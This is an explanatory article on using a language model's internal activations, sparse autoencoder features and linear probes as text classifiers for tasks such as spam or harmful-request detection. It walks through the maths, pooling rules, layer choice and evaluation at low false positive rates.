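# Using a language model's internal activations and features as classifiers

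## Background on activations, features and probes

A text classifier sorts texts into categories, such as spam and ordinary mail, or harmful requests and harmless ones. People usually train a model specifically for this. But many services already run a large language model over the same texts for another reason. For example, an email assistant has to process a whole message to summarise it. As the model processes a text, it computes many intermediate numbers, called *activations*, and these often differ between spam and ordinary mail in ways that very simple arithmetic can detect. The practical question is how well an operator can classify texts using only these numbers, without building and running a second model.

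### What a language model computes as it reads

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding step turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and a stack of layers then revises the vectors in sequence. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) had 96 layers. Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it in terms of its *residual stream*, a running vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each vector has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

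Attention, one of the two kinds of operation in a layer, copies information from one token's stream into another's, so the vector at the last word of an email can carry information about the subject line. Anyone using these vectors therefore has to choose which layer to read and how to turn one vector per token into one classification per message.

Anything meaningful in the residual stream has to be a direction, meaning a particular weighted mixture of all the entries. Interpreting a single entry, say the 212th, does not work well, because one could rotate the whole space of the residual stream, rotate the model's weights to match, and get a model that behaves identically with every entry different.

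### Linear rules and the first probes

The simplest way to read a direction is with a linear rule. The rule multiplies each entry of the activation vector x by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant b. This gives the score w · x + b, and a message counts as spam if its score is above some cutoff. The weights w are a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far x extends along it. A *probe* is a small classifier, usually of this form, trained on a model's activations while the model's own weights stay fixed.

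Researchers first used probes to study networks. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a linear classifier to each layer of several image-recognition networks, which let them take measurements throughout a network without affecting it. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories, a probe on the raw input misclassified 99% of test images. The error fell at almost every later block of layers and reached 31% at the last one.

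A network's layers can only transform the information in its input, not add to it. But they can put that information into a form that a simple rule can use, which is why a probe can pick out spam. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a picture of a lion beside the same image file printed as hexadecimal code. The code holds at least as much information, but a person can quickly recognize the lion only from the picture.

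They also found something that should restrain enthusiasm. On a small network for recognising handwritten digits, they fitted probes before the network had any training at all, when its weights were random. The random layers still cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%. So a probe that works is weak evidence that the network has learned the concept in question. (An operator who only wants a spam filter may not care. Anyone making claims about what the model represents should.)

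Alain and Bengio mostly trained their probes on the labels their networks already had, but noted that any other labels would work. Researchers later used other labels to probe language models, and *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Azaria and Mitchell with doing so in 2023 for whether a statement is true. By January 2026 probes had become candidates for practical monitoring. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google DeepMind, compared several probe designs with classifiers made from whole language models, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), from Anthropic, used linear probes to detect harmful content while a model was still writing its response.

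### Why a concept might lie along a direction

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that concepts correspond to directions in a model's activation space, though there is no guarantee that spam or any other concept does. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave the hypothesis the form most researchers now use, in which each concept has its own direction and an activation vector is a sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its concept is present. A concept may be a complicated function of the text, because only the step from concepts to activations has to be linear.

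There are three reasons to expect a network to store concepts as directions in its activations. First, most of a network's computation consists of weighted sums, and a weighted sum gives a larger output the better its input matches a pattern. Second, the next layer can use a concept stored along a direction in a single step, whereas a concept stored in a more complicated way would take several. Third, directions may let a network generalise from fewer examples. The second reason matters most here because a linear probe performs the same operation as a neuron in the next layer, so it can detect a concept that the network has stored in a form that layer can use.

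*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists studies that found directions for the sentiment of film reviews, truthfulness, political perspective and refusal. It also lists exceptions. Some models represent the days of the week as a circle and numbers as a spiral, and one study found no linear representation for relations that seldom come up in text, such as which chief executive runs which company. The strong version of the hypothesis, that every concept is a direction, is therefore false. The weak version, that some concepts are directions, is true, but it can't be used to predict whether a particular concept is one.

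A probe's accuracy can also depend heavily on how one defines the label. Lee and colleagues describe a study of a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes that classified pieces as black or white were right only 62–75% of the time. When the researchers relabelled the same pieces as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99%. The information was already in the activations, but it was organised by player to move rather than by colour. Whether a linear rule can find spam therefore depends on the model, the layer, the definition of spam and the set of messages.

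A language model represents far more concepts than its activation vectors have entries. Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed in toy networks how this can work. When concepts rarely occur together, a network can fit five of them into two dimensions by giving them directions that point to the corners of a pentagon. This is called superposition. Because the directions are not at right angles, the presence of one concept makes others appear faintly present, an effect called interference.

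Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out what interference means for a linear reader. Suppose the model writes concept j along a vector a_j, with strength z_j, and a probe reads concept i with a vector b_i. The probe's output is then

b_i · x = z_i (b_i · a_i) + the sum over all other concepts j of z_j (b_i · a_j).

The first term is the wanted signal, and the rest is interference. To read "cat" without interference from "happy", the probe has to be at right angles to the vector for "happy", even if the vectors for "cat" and "happy" are not at right angles to each other. So the best direction for reading a concept may differ from the direction in which the model writes it.

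Garg and colleagues also proved that a model can store concepts linearly in its activations without a linear probe being able to recover them. If there are m possible concepts, of which at most k are present at once, about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough to store them so that some non-linear procedure can recover them all. Linear probes need roughly k² log m dimensions to do the same. Doubling k therefore roughly doubles the dimensions needed for non-linear recovery and quadruples those needed for linear recovery.

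### Sparse autoencoders and features

A *sparse autoencoder* finds many directions without the labels that a probe needs to find one. It is a separate, shallow network that learns to turn each activation vector into a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then to rebuild the vector from that list.

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, set out the arithmetic. The encoder multiplies the activation vector x by a matrix, adds a constant vector and applies a function that sets small values to zero:

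f = σ(Ex + b).

The decoder multiplies the list f by a second matrix and adds another constant vector, which gives the reconstruction x̂ = Df + c. Training adjusts both halves, over billions of tokens of ordinary text, to make the following quantity small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (the number of non-zero entries in f).

The first part penalises bad reconstructions, the second penalises long descriptions, and λ sets their relative weight. In this version, each entry also has its own learned threshold and is set to zero if it falls below it.

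Each entry in the list is a *feature* and has a matching column in D, which is a direction in activation space. Lieberum and colleagues call the entries "latents" to distinguish them from the concepts that people hope they represent. Researchers find out what a feature responds to by reading the texts that activate it. Lee and colleagues mention a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and one for words beginning with "w" in a much smaller model.

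Training these networks takes a lot of computing power. The Gemma Scope project trained more than 400 of them for Google's Gemma 2 models, each with between about 16,000 and a million features, and used over a fifth of the computing power that went into training GPT-3. The trained networks are free to download. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides them for every layer of the newer Gemma 3 models, so someone who runs one of the Gemma models can start with a ready-made list of features for it.

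*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats a feature's description as a hypothesis to be tested on new examples, including near misses that should not activate the feature. Information can also be present in the activations when the feature that describes it is inactive. Training may split one concept over several features, or a specialised feature may absorb part of a broader one. For example, a "scam" feature might stay at zero on a lottery scam because a "lottery" feature is active in its place. The features also reconstruct the activations imperfectly, so the list of active features leaves out some of the information. *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus and colleagues) uses the term "raw activations" for the original numbers, before they are decomposed into features.

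### The options, by how much one trains

An operator with a language model and a classification task can train almost nothing, or a great deal.

| Option | What training changes | What labelled examples are for |
|---|---|---|
| A cutoff on one existing feature | Nothing | Choosing the feature and placing the cutoff |
| A small probe on a frozen model | One weight per input number, and a constant | Fitting the weights, then placing the cutoff |
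| Retraining the last layers | The final layer or layers, in a copy that branches off from the main model | Fitting those layers, then placing the cutoff |
| Fine-tuning a separate model | The weights of a whole second model | Fitting that model, then placing the cutoff |

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested every option in the table except the first row. They used a single task, detecting prompts that seek help with biological weapons. Their training set had about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmless. For the third option, they retrained only the final layer, then the last two, four, eight and so on, up to half the model. The retrained layers branch off from the main model, so the model that answers users is unchanged.

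Only the first of these four options is strictly classification "without new training", a phrase enthusiasts sometimes use for classifying with activations. Even that option relies on a sparse autoencoder that somebody had to train, though only once and with no particular task in mind. It also needs labelled examples, because a reading of 3.2 on a feature called "unsolicited offers" can't be interpreted without knowing what spam and ordinary mail typically score on it.

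A prompted classifier, which is a language model asked a question such as "is this spam?", also involves no training for the task. It isn't in the table because it uses the model's answer rather than its activations.

### Measuring a classifier when the target is rare

*Recall*, or the true positive rate, is the share of positive examples that a classifier catches: of all the spam, how much did it flag? The *false positive rate* is the share of negative examples that it flags wrongly. Lowering the cutoff raises both. *AUC* sums up the trade-off over all possible cutoffs. It is the chance that the classifier gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. (The letters stand for "area under the curve", the curve being recall plotted against the false positive rate.)

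Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 messages, of which 10,000 (1%) are spam. A filter with 90% recall catches 9,000 of the spam messages. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags 9,900 of the 990,000 ordinary messages, so more than half of the flagged messages are not spam. If its false positive rate is 0.1%, it flags only 990 ordinary messages, and about 90% of the flagged messages are spam.

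Harmful requests to a chatbot are probably much rarer than spam; Cunningham and colleagues assume they make up a negligible share of real traffic. If one message in 10,000 were harmful, the same filter at the stricter setting would catch 90 harmful messages and wrongly flag about 1,000 harmless ones.

AUC, the figure that studies most often report, can hide large differences at low false positive rates, because rates below 1% take up only a hundredth of the curve's width. One classifier could catch everything in that range and another nothing, and their AUCs might still differ by only 0.01. Cunningham and colleagues therefore used a version of AUC with a logarithmic scale, covering false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%. Measuring such low rates also takes a lot of harmless text. On 1,000 harmless messages, a filter with a 0.1% false positive rate makes one mistake on average, but could easily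 make none or three.

All of these figures describe performance on a particular set of test data. A classifier with good figures can still fail under *distribution shift*, which is a difference between the data it was trained on and the data it is used on. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* recounts Levinstein and Herrmann's finding that probes trained to tell true statements from false ones failed on something as basic as negation. The probes had probably learned to detect something that correlated with truth in the training data, rather than truth itself.

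Such a *spurious cue* can be very crude. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes earlier probes for malicious inputs that relied on trigger words and the phrasing of instructions. Classifiers that only counted words did just as well on the original data, and both kinds failed on new data. A word counter is easy to build, so it is a sensible first comparison for any probe, ideally on texts whose vocabulary does not reveal the label.

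## Using an existing feature without training a classifier

The easiest option is to pick one feature from an already trained sparse autoencoder and flag a text whenever that feature is active enough. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) treats a sparse autoencoder as a set of linear probes whose labels are not yet known. This is literally true of the Gemma Scope autoencoders, where each feature is a probe's weighted sum, w · x + b, with values below a threshold set to zero. To detect spam, for example, the operator has to find out whether any of perhaps 100,000 features already detects it.

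Using an existing feature is worth trying. The same list of features can serve different tasks, such as detecting spam or medical questions. The operator can find candidates quickly by searching the features' written descriptions or by comparing a few examples of each kind. Before relying on a feature, the operator can also read the texts on which it fires (has a value above zero), and might notice that a supposed spam feature fires on unsubscribe links.

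Another advantage is that an existing feature was not fitted to the labels, so it cannot have learned their mistakes. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that fires on ungrammatical text. In CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, many of the sentences on which the feature differed from the labels were ungrammatical but labelled grammatical. A majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. On the mislabelled sentences, the feature was more accurate than a probe trained on raw activations. But the two were about equally accurate over the whole sample, so the feature must have been less accurate on the correctly labelled sentences.

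### From messages to a cutoff

An operator with some labelled messages would go through these steps:

1. Run each message through the language model up to the layer that the autoencoder covers, and pass every token's vector through the encoder.
2. Find candidate features, by description or by ranking all the features on how differently they behave on spam and ordinary mail.
3. Score each message by the candidate's highest value on any of its tokens.
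4. Choose a cutoff, and check it on messages that played no part in the choice.

The third step takes the maximum because the incriminating part of a long email may be a single line, which an average would dilute. Kantamneni and colleagues instead read features only at the last token, while Jørgensen and Hansen used the share of tokens on which a feature is active.

Computing one autoencoder feature requires only that feature's column of encoder weights, so it adds a single weighted sum per token. TopK autoencoders are an exception. They keep only the k largest feature values at each token, so one has to compute all the values to know whether a particular feature is kept.

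In an invented example, four spam messages score 4.1, 3.0, 0 and 2.2 on some feature, and six ordinary messages score 0, 0, 0.4, 0, 1.1 and 0.

| Flag messages scoring | Spam caught | Ordinary messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 or more | 1 of 4 | 0 of 6 |
| 2 or more | 3 of 4 | 0 of 6 |
| 1 or more | 3 of 4 | 1 of 6 |
| 0.2 or more | 3 of 4 | 2 of 6 |
| 0 or more | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 |

A cutoff of 2 is the best here, with a recall of 3/4 and no false positives. However, six ordinary messages are far too few to show that the false positive rate is low. The AUC is 0.83 if a tie counts as half a win.

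The third spam message scores exactly zero, as do four of the ordinary messages, so no cutoff can catch it without flagging every message. A probe on raw activations would give each of these five messages a different score, and the operator could accept some false positives to catch the spam. A feature's encoder, however, sets all the low values to zero. The operator could read the weighted sum before that step, which would separate the five messages, but the spam would not necessarily score highest.

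The ranking in the second step can also go wrong. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents a tool that can rank features by *precision*, the percentage of the texts activating a feature that belong to a chosen class. Ranking by precision works well for exploring what a model has learned, but a feature that activates on only three messages, all of them spam, gets a perfect score even if it misses a thousand other spam messages.

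Jørgensen and Hansen use a score that takes account of both kinds of error:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + r × FP + FN).

TP is the number of positive texts caught, FN the number missed and FP the number of negative texts flagged. In the ordinary F1 score, r is 1. Their version sets r to imitate a chosen rate of positives, whatever the rate in the labelled data, and they got the best results by assuming one positive in a thousand. In the invented example, where 40% of the messages are spam, this assumption makes r 666. Lowering the cutoff from 2 to 1 adds one false positive, which reduces the ordinary F1 from 0.86 to 0.75 and the adjusted F1 from 0.86 to 0.01. This severe penalty is reasonable for an operator whose target is rare.

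### The sentiment neuron

The best-known success of a single number as a classifier predates sparse autoencoders for language models. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character) in 82 million Amazon product reviews, without labels showing which reviews were favourable. They used a recurrent network rather than a transformer. A recurrent network reads text in order and updates a running state, which in this case consisted of 4,096 numbers.

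The researchers then trained a linear classifier on the final state, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero. OpenAI writes in its blog post *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* that the classifier used surprisingly few of the 4,096 units, and that one of them was highly predictive by itself. On IMDB film reviews, this unit's values formed two separate peaks, one for negative reviews and one for positive. A cutoff between them classified 92.30% of test reviews correctly. A classifier using all 4,096 units got 92.88%, so the single unit held almost all the information about sentiment that the network had retained. A strong conventional classifier based on short word sequences got 91.87%, and the best system of the time got 94.09%.

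We shouldn't expect this of every concept. Tracking whether a reviewer is pleased is unusually useful for predicting the text of reviews, and few concepts are as useful to a general language model. This type of network also helps because it updates each entry of its state separately, whereas the individual entries of a transformer's residual stream have no special meaning.

The network performed worse on text less like its training data. On Yelp reviews of businesses, accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples, even with the full state. With all the labelled data it reached 95.22%, slightly below the 95.64% of a linear classifier that used 500,000 common word sequences. Radford and colleagues suggest that hospitality and location matter in Yelp reviews but rarely come up in product reviews.

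Finding and interpreting the unit also required labels. When *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (posted 2025) repeated the experiment, it again found a strongly predictive unit, but high values went with the opposite sentiment. Using the old cutoff on the new network would have misclassified nearly every review.

### What good single features respond to

Kantamneni and colleagues looked for the best single feature for each of 113 classification tasks, using Gemma 2 9B and an autoencoder with about 131,000 features. Some features scored very high, but several of these don't detect what they appear to detect.

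One task was to tell whether a passage contained the phrase "living room". The best feature had an AUC of 0.99, and its description, about rooms in a house and particularly living rooms, matched the task. When the researchers translated the test passages into French, its AUC fell to 0.64. They then had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages. The feature was more active on the English phrase than on any of the translations, and not active at all on the French. It was detecting the English phrase, and a text search for "living room" would have done the same job with far less computation.

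The best feature for places in Italy had an AUC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so an operator who searched the descriptions for "Italy" would have missed it.

A high score can also come from a flaw in the data. One feature scored about 0.99 on each of three different categories of news, which a feature that tracks a topic would not do. It also separated short passages from long ones perfectly, and Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that it was classifying the news by length. Another feature distinguished text by ChatGPT from text by people with an AUC of 0.82, but fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The researchers were reading the feature at the last token, and the AI texts in that collection more often ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space. A probe trained on raw activations from the same data also reacted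 most strongly to punctuation, so inspecting either classifier would have revealed the flaw.

One task was to detect spam text messages. The best single feature had an AUC of 0.907, and its description was about text messaging and SMS. Presumably it works because spam texts often include instructions to text a number. If so, it would also fire on a friend's message like "text me when you land". A probe on the raw activations of the same layer had an AUC of 0.999.

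### Choosing a feature by its description

All of these features came from comparing labelled examples. Choosing a feature by its description alone would need labels only to set the cutoff, but it works much less well.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 500 concepts from Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can look up features and read descriptions of them written by language models. For each concept, a language model wrote passages that included it. Some of the negative test examples were difficult because they used a related word in a different sense. The simplest alternative tested was the *difference of means*, which subtracts the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive examples and uses the result as the direction w, so the score is w · x. It used 144 labelled examples per concept.

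| Method | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| Asking a language model | 0.929 |
| Best feature according to the labelled examples | 0.917 |
| Counting words | 0.914 |
| Feature whose description names the concept | 0.695 |

Using labels to choose the feature closes about 90% of the gap between choosing it by description and using the difference of means. So for most of these concepts a decent feature existed, but choosing by description picked the wrong one. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the poor result to the automatic descriptions, which tend to be about particular words and miss more abstract ideas.

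The figure of 0.917 is less impressive than it looks, because a word counter did about as well. Language models asked to write about a concept tend to use its typical vocabulary, so anything that reacts to those words can do well on the test. The paper also gives the rule for combining tokens as the maximum in one place and the mean in another. Using the mean would disadvantage features that fire on a single word. The features still fell short when only about 1% of examples were positive, although features that are so rarely active might have been expected to raise few false alarms.

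Much of the trouble with feature descriptions comes from how they are produced. Typically, a language model reads the texts on which a feature is most active and summarises what they have in common. A second model may then check whether the summary predicts the feature's activity on other texts. Suppose a feature fires on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" appears nowhere else in the sample, the model will describe the feature as firing on "Tom", and the description will pass the check. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives this example and reports an informal test in which language models turned the descriptions of some features into search patterns, which the researchers compared with the features' actual behaviour. About half of the descriptions were almost perfect. The others were too broad to varying degrees, so they covered texts on which the feature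 is inactive.

Several newer methods test a feature's description by writing texts that should activate the feature and texts that should not. *SAGE* (2025) tested a feature described as "multithreading synchronization" and found that it fired on locks in Python, C++ and Java code, but not on a sentence about a man locking a door. That description was vague but usable. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports two worse descriptions. One feature was described as being about web development, but texts written to fit that description did not activate it, because it responds to the programming language Dart. Another was described as being about third-person singular verbs, but it fires on the word "Hates" in film titles. Both papers chose these examples to demonstrate their own methods, so the examples are weak evidence of how common such errors are.

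Searching by description could also miss useful features whose descriptions seem unrelated to the task. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) used labelled data to select features of two language models that carried information about summary quality. Most of the features' Neuronpedia descriptions had nothing to do with quality, and many were about numbers or code, though a few mentioned writing style or errors. Either the descriptions are wrong, or the features track quality through something incidental, as the punctuation feature did with AI text. An operator would need to know which explanation is right before relying on the features.

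A better approach is to get the descriptions from labelled data. Jørgensen and Hansen used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums whose users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They matched features to tags with the adjusted F1 score, then tested each match by setting the feature to a high value while the model wrote and checking whether the topic appeared in the text. The topic appeared far more reliably than it did for randomly chosen features tested against their Neuronpedia descriptions. This is good evidence that the labels were right, but the test only measures a feature's effect on what the model writes. A feature that reliably makes the model write about baseball may still fail to activate on many posts about baseball.

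### Features that fail to fire

Even a correct description covers only what a feature responds to when it fires, not how often it stays at zero when it should fire, as the feature in the invented example does. Tian, Tian and Hu measured this without using descriptions in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025). They showed GPT-4.1-mini 15 snippets that activate a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of those activated the feature.

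Most features did well, but of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 out of 1 on a standard test of interpretability, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new snippets, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. To check whether the new snippets were at fault, the researchers showed people 62 that had failed to activate their features, mixed with others. People judged 79% of the failed snippets indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of snippets that had activated it.

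Larger autoencoders had lower average sensitivity, at 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million features compared with 0.92 to 0.94 for those with 65,000. One known cause of missed examples is that narrower features absorb parts of broader ones. An operator who moves to a larger autoencoder to find a more specific feature should therefore expect that feature to miss more examples.

These figures probably overstate how well the features perform. Tian and colleagues left out features that were rare or that needed a longer context, which excluded 79% of the features in the million-feature autoencoders. They also measured each feature against its own typical examples. If a spam feature's examples were all about lottery prizes, it could fire on 95% of the texts resembling them and still miss most spam.

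### Which tasks one feature can carry

A single feature can work as a classifier when the target is one topic or one kind of wording, the feature covers the language of the texts, and some misses are acceptable. For example, the best feature for picking out basketball players from a list of athletes had an AUC of 0.94. A single feature is also suitable for searching a large archive for discussions of a subject, since a person will read the results anyway. It can improve on a keyword search if it responds to one sense of an ambiguous word, as the feature for locks in code does.

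Spam and harmful requests are bad fits for this method because each is a collection of different things that people group together by how they want to treat them. Fake invoices, miracle pills and lottery wins have little in common as text, so there is no particular reason to expect an autoencoder trained only to reconstruct activations to have a shared feature for them. Kantamneni and colleagues found that even picking out the politicians among historical figures took eight features.

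Using an existing feature still requires labelled examples. Descriptions are too unreliable to use alone, so the operator needs some examples to choose the feature and more to set the cutoff. In *AxBench*, Wu and colleagues got a better classifier by subtracting the average activation of one class from that of the other than by using the same 144 examples to choose a feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a supervised probe when the target is known, and using sparse autoencoders when a reusable list of features is valuable in itself. An analyst with fifty questions about the same messages, or with no clear question yet, would benefit from such a list, but someone who only wants to block spam usually wouldn't.

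## Training a small probe on raw activations

An operator who finds no good feature for spam can still train a probe on the raw activations. The probe can combine whatever the model has computed about fake invoices, miracle pills and lottery wins.

A linear probe may be enough, because the language model's activations already encode much of the information the classifier needs, and the labels are needed only to find a useful direction in them. A linear probe on Llama 3.3 70B has just 8,192 weights and a constant, compared with the model's 70 billion weights. Training the probe doesn't change the model, so the operator can replace the probe without retesting the assistant.

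In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used about 8,000 synthetic messages to train probes on Llama 3.3 70B to recognise conversations in which a bad answer could cause serious harm. On six other datasets, including medical notes, chatbot conversations and social media posts, the main probe had a mean AUC of 0.916. A classifier that used only word statistics did far worse on the same tests, so the probe relied on more than word counts. But at a false positive rate of 1%, their best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases.

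A probe takes minutes to train if the operator first reduces each message to one vector. McKenzie and colleagues instead kept the vectors for every token, and training took up to two hours on one graphics processor, after a separate run to compute the activations. Storing all 414 GB of data cost them less than $10 a month.

### Logistic regression

Logistic regression, the usual way to fit a probe, turns the score into a probability of spam:

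p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b)).

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a score of 2 gives 0.88. Training looks for the w and b that make the following quantity as small as possible:

−(1/N) × the sum over all N messages of [y_i log p_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − p_i)] + α‖w‖².

Here y_i is 1 if message i is spam and 0 if it isn't, and p_i is the probability the probe gives that the message is spam. The first part of the formula penalises confident mistakes heavily. A spam message adds about 0.1 to the sum if the probe gives it a probability of 0.9, but about 4.6 if the probe gives it 0.01. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses this formula to train probes that tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

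The second part, α‖w‖², penalises large weights, which matters because a probe usually has far more weights than training examples. With 8,192 weights and 200 messages, a linear rule can almost always separate the two classes perfectly, even if the labels are random. The penalty favours rules that need only small weights, which tend to rely on large, consistent differences between the classes rather than coincidences. The operator can choose α by testing several values on messages left out of training.

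Alain and Bengio point out that fitting a linear classifier in this way is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, as it might with a large neural network.

### The difference of means

The difference-of-means probe requires no search for the best weights. If μ₊ is the average activation vector of the spam messages and μ₋ that of the ordinary ones, then

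w = μ₊ − μ₋.

Suppose the activation vectors had only two entries and averaged (3, 1) for spam and (1, 2) for ordinary messages. The direction is (3 − 1, 1 − 2) = (2, −1), so a message's score is twice its first entry minus its second. The spam average scores 5 and the ordinary average scores 0. A natural cutoff is 2.5, the score of the point halfway between them, (2, 1.5). A new message at (2.5, 1) scores 2 × 2.5 − 1 = 4, so the probe classifies it as spam. With this cutoff, the probe assigns each message to whichever average is nearer.

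The rule ignores how much the messages vary around their averages. Say the first entry also depends on a message's length, so that it varies a lot within both classes. A high first entry is then weak evidence of spam, but the probe gives it double weight anyway. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, give a corrected version:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋),

where Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each entry varies within the classes and how the entries vary together. This is the same as linear discriminant analysis, a statistical method from 1936. If the first entry has a variance of 4, the second has a variance of 1, and the two vary independently, the corrected direction is (0.5, −1) and the midpoint scores −0.5. A message at (4, 3) scores 5 under the original rule, well above the cutoff of 2.5, so that rule calls it spam. Under the corrected rule it scores −1, and the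 probe calls it ordinary.

The correction is hard to apply with few labels. For vectors with 8,192 entries, Σ has more than 33 million distinct numbers, and it has no inverse unless there are more messages than entries. The operator would need a further approximation.

Logistic regression also adjusts for this kind of interference from other concepts. Marks and Tegmark treat that as a weakness because the adjustment tilts the probe away from the direction they wanted to find, along which a model represents truth. In their experiments, the difference of means classified statements about as accurately as logistic regression, and altering activations along the difference-of-means direction had more effect on the model's output. For a spam filter, however, the tilt is an advantage as long as new messages vary in the same ways as the training messages.

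Any method based on averages can fail when the target class contains several different kinds of example. If half the spam were at (5, 0) and the other half at (−3, 4), the spam average would be (1, 2), the same as the ordinary average, so their difference would be (0, 0) and give no direction. No other linear rule could separate the classes either, since the ordinary messages would lie between the two groups of spam. This is less of a problem when activation vectors have thousands of entries, because both kinds of spam are more likely to differ from ordinary mail along some shared direction.

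### Turning many tokens into one score

A pooling rule combines a message's token scores into a single score. Suppose a message has four tokens whose scores w · a_s are 0, 0, 6 and −2, where a_s is the vector of token s.

| Pooling rule | Score for a message of S tokens | Score in the example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (1/S) × the sum of w · a_s | 1 | One incriminating line in a long message |
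| Maximum | The largest w · a_s | 6 | Context that makes an alarming word harmless |
| Last token | w · a_S | −2 | Anything the model has not carried forward to the end |
| Learned attention | The sum of u_s × (v · a_s) | 4.1 | Evidence on tokens that get little weight |

In the last row, the weights u_s add up to 1 and come from a second learned direction, q:

u_s = e^(q · a_s) / (the sum over all tokens t of e^(q · a_t)).

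The direction v scores each token, as w does, and q determines how much each token counts. In the example, if v gives the same four scores as w and q · a_s is 0, 0, 2 and 0, the third token gets 71% of the weight.

McKenzie and colleagues also tried a weighted average of the token scores, with each token's weight proportional to e^(score/φ). A very large φ gives the mean and a very small one gives the maximum. They used φ = 5, which gives 3.1 in the example.

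On their task, learned attention, this intermediate rule and the plain mean did best, with only small differences between them. The last token did consistently poorly. The researchers suggest that whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on the whole conversation, which would favour rules that use every token. The maximum did nearly as well as the best rules on one set of doctor-patient conversations, where a few specific words may have been enough to classify them.

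A probe with learned attention can put too much weight on the wrong words. In one of the paper's examples, the probe gave a high score to the word "jammer" but put most of its weight on "research" and "purposes", so it rated the request as low-stakes.

Other rules work better on other tasks. EleutherAI's *attention probes* compared rules on two groups of datasets, using two small Gemma models. The mean generally beat the last token on the first group, which included product reviews, news and attempts to get round a chatbot's restrictions, while the last token generally won on the second. Attention with eight separate pairs of q and v mostly beat the mean, but a single pair had mixed results on the first group. On the second group, attention was not clearly better than the last token. EleutherAI's version could have learned to put all its weight on the last token, so the trouble was in fitting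 the rule.

The information in the last token's vector also depends on which token it is. Marks and Tegmark found that, in short statements such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada.", the vector at the closing full stop carries information about whether the whole statement is true. Vectors taken from the final word sometimes grouped statements by that word, such as those ending in "China". An operator who uses the last token should therefore end every message the same way.

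No single rule should be the default, but the mean and the last token both take little enough compute to try on the same labelled messages. Very long texts need further rules, which *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* develops.

### Choosing a layer

Operators usually choose a layer by cross-validation. They divide the labelled messages into five parts, train a probe on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has served as the test. They do this for every layer and choose the one with the best average result. McKenzie and colleagues found that probe accuracy on Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers, rose until layer 30 and then slowly declined. They used layer 31.

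*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* uses difference-of-means probes for this search because they are quick to compute for all 32 layers of its model. It also accounts for matched pairs of examples when splitting the data. For spam, the equivalent would be keeping near-identical copies from one campaign in the same split. Otherwise, a layer would score higher on the test because the probe had already seen some of the messages.

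An operator with too few labels to compare layers could start with one a little past the middle of the model. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 54,000 tests of probes on nine language models, covering 24 classification tasks in 31 languages. Probes worked best around 70% of the way through the Qwen3 models and near 50% of the way through the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models.

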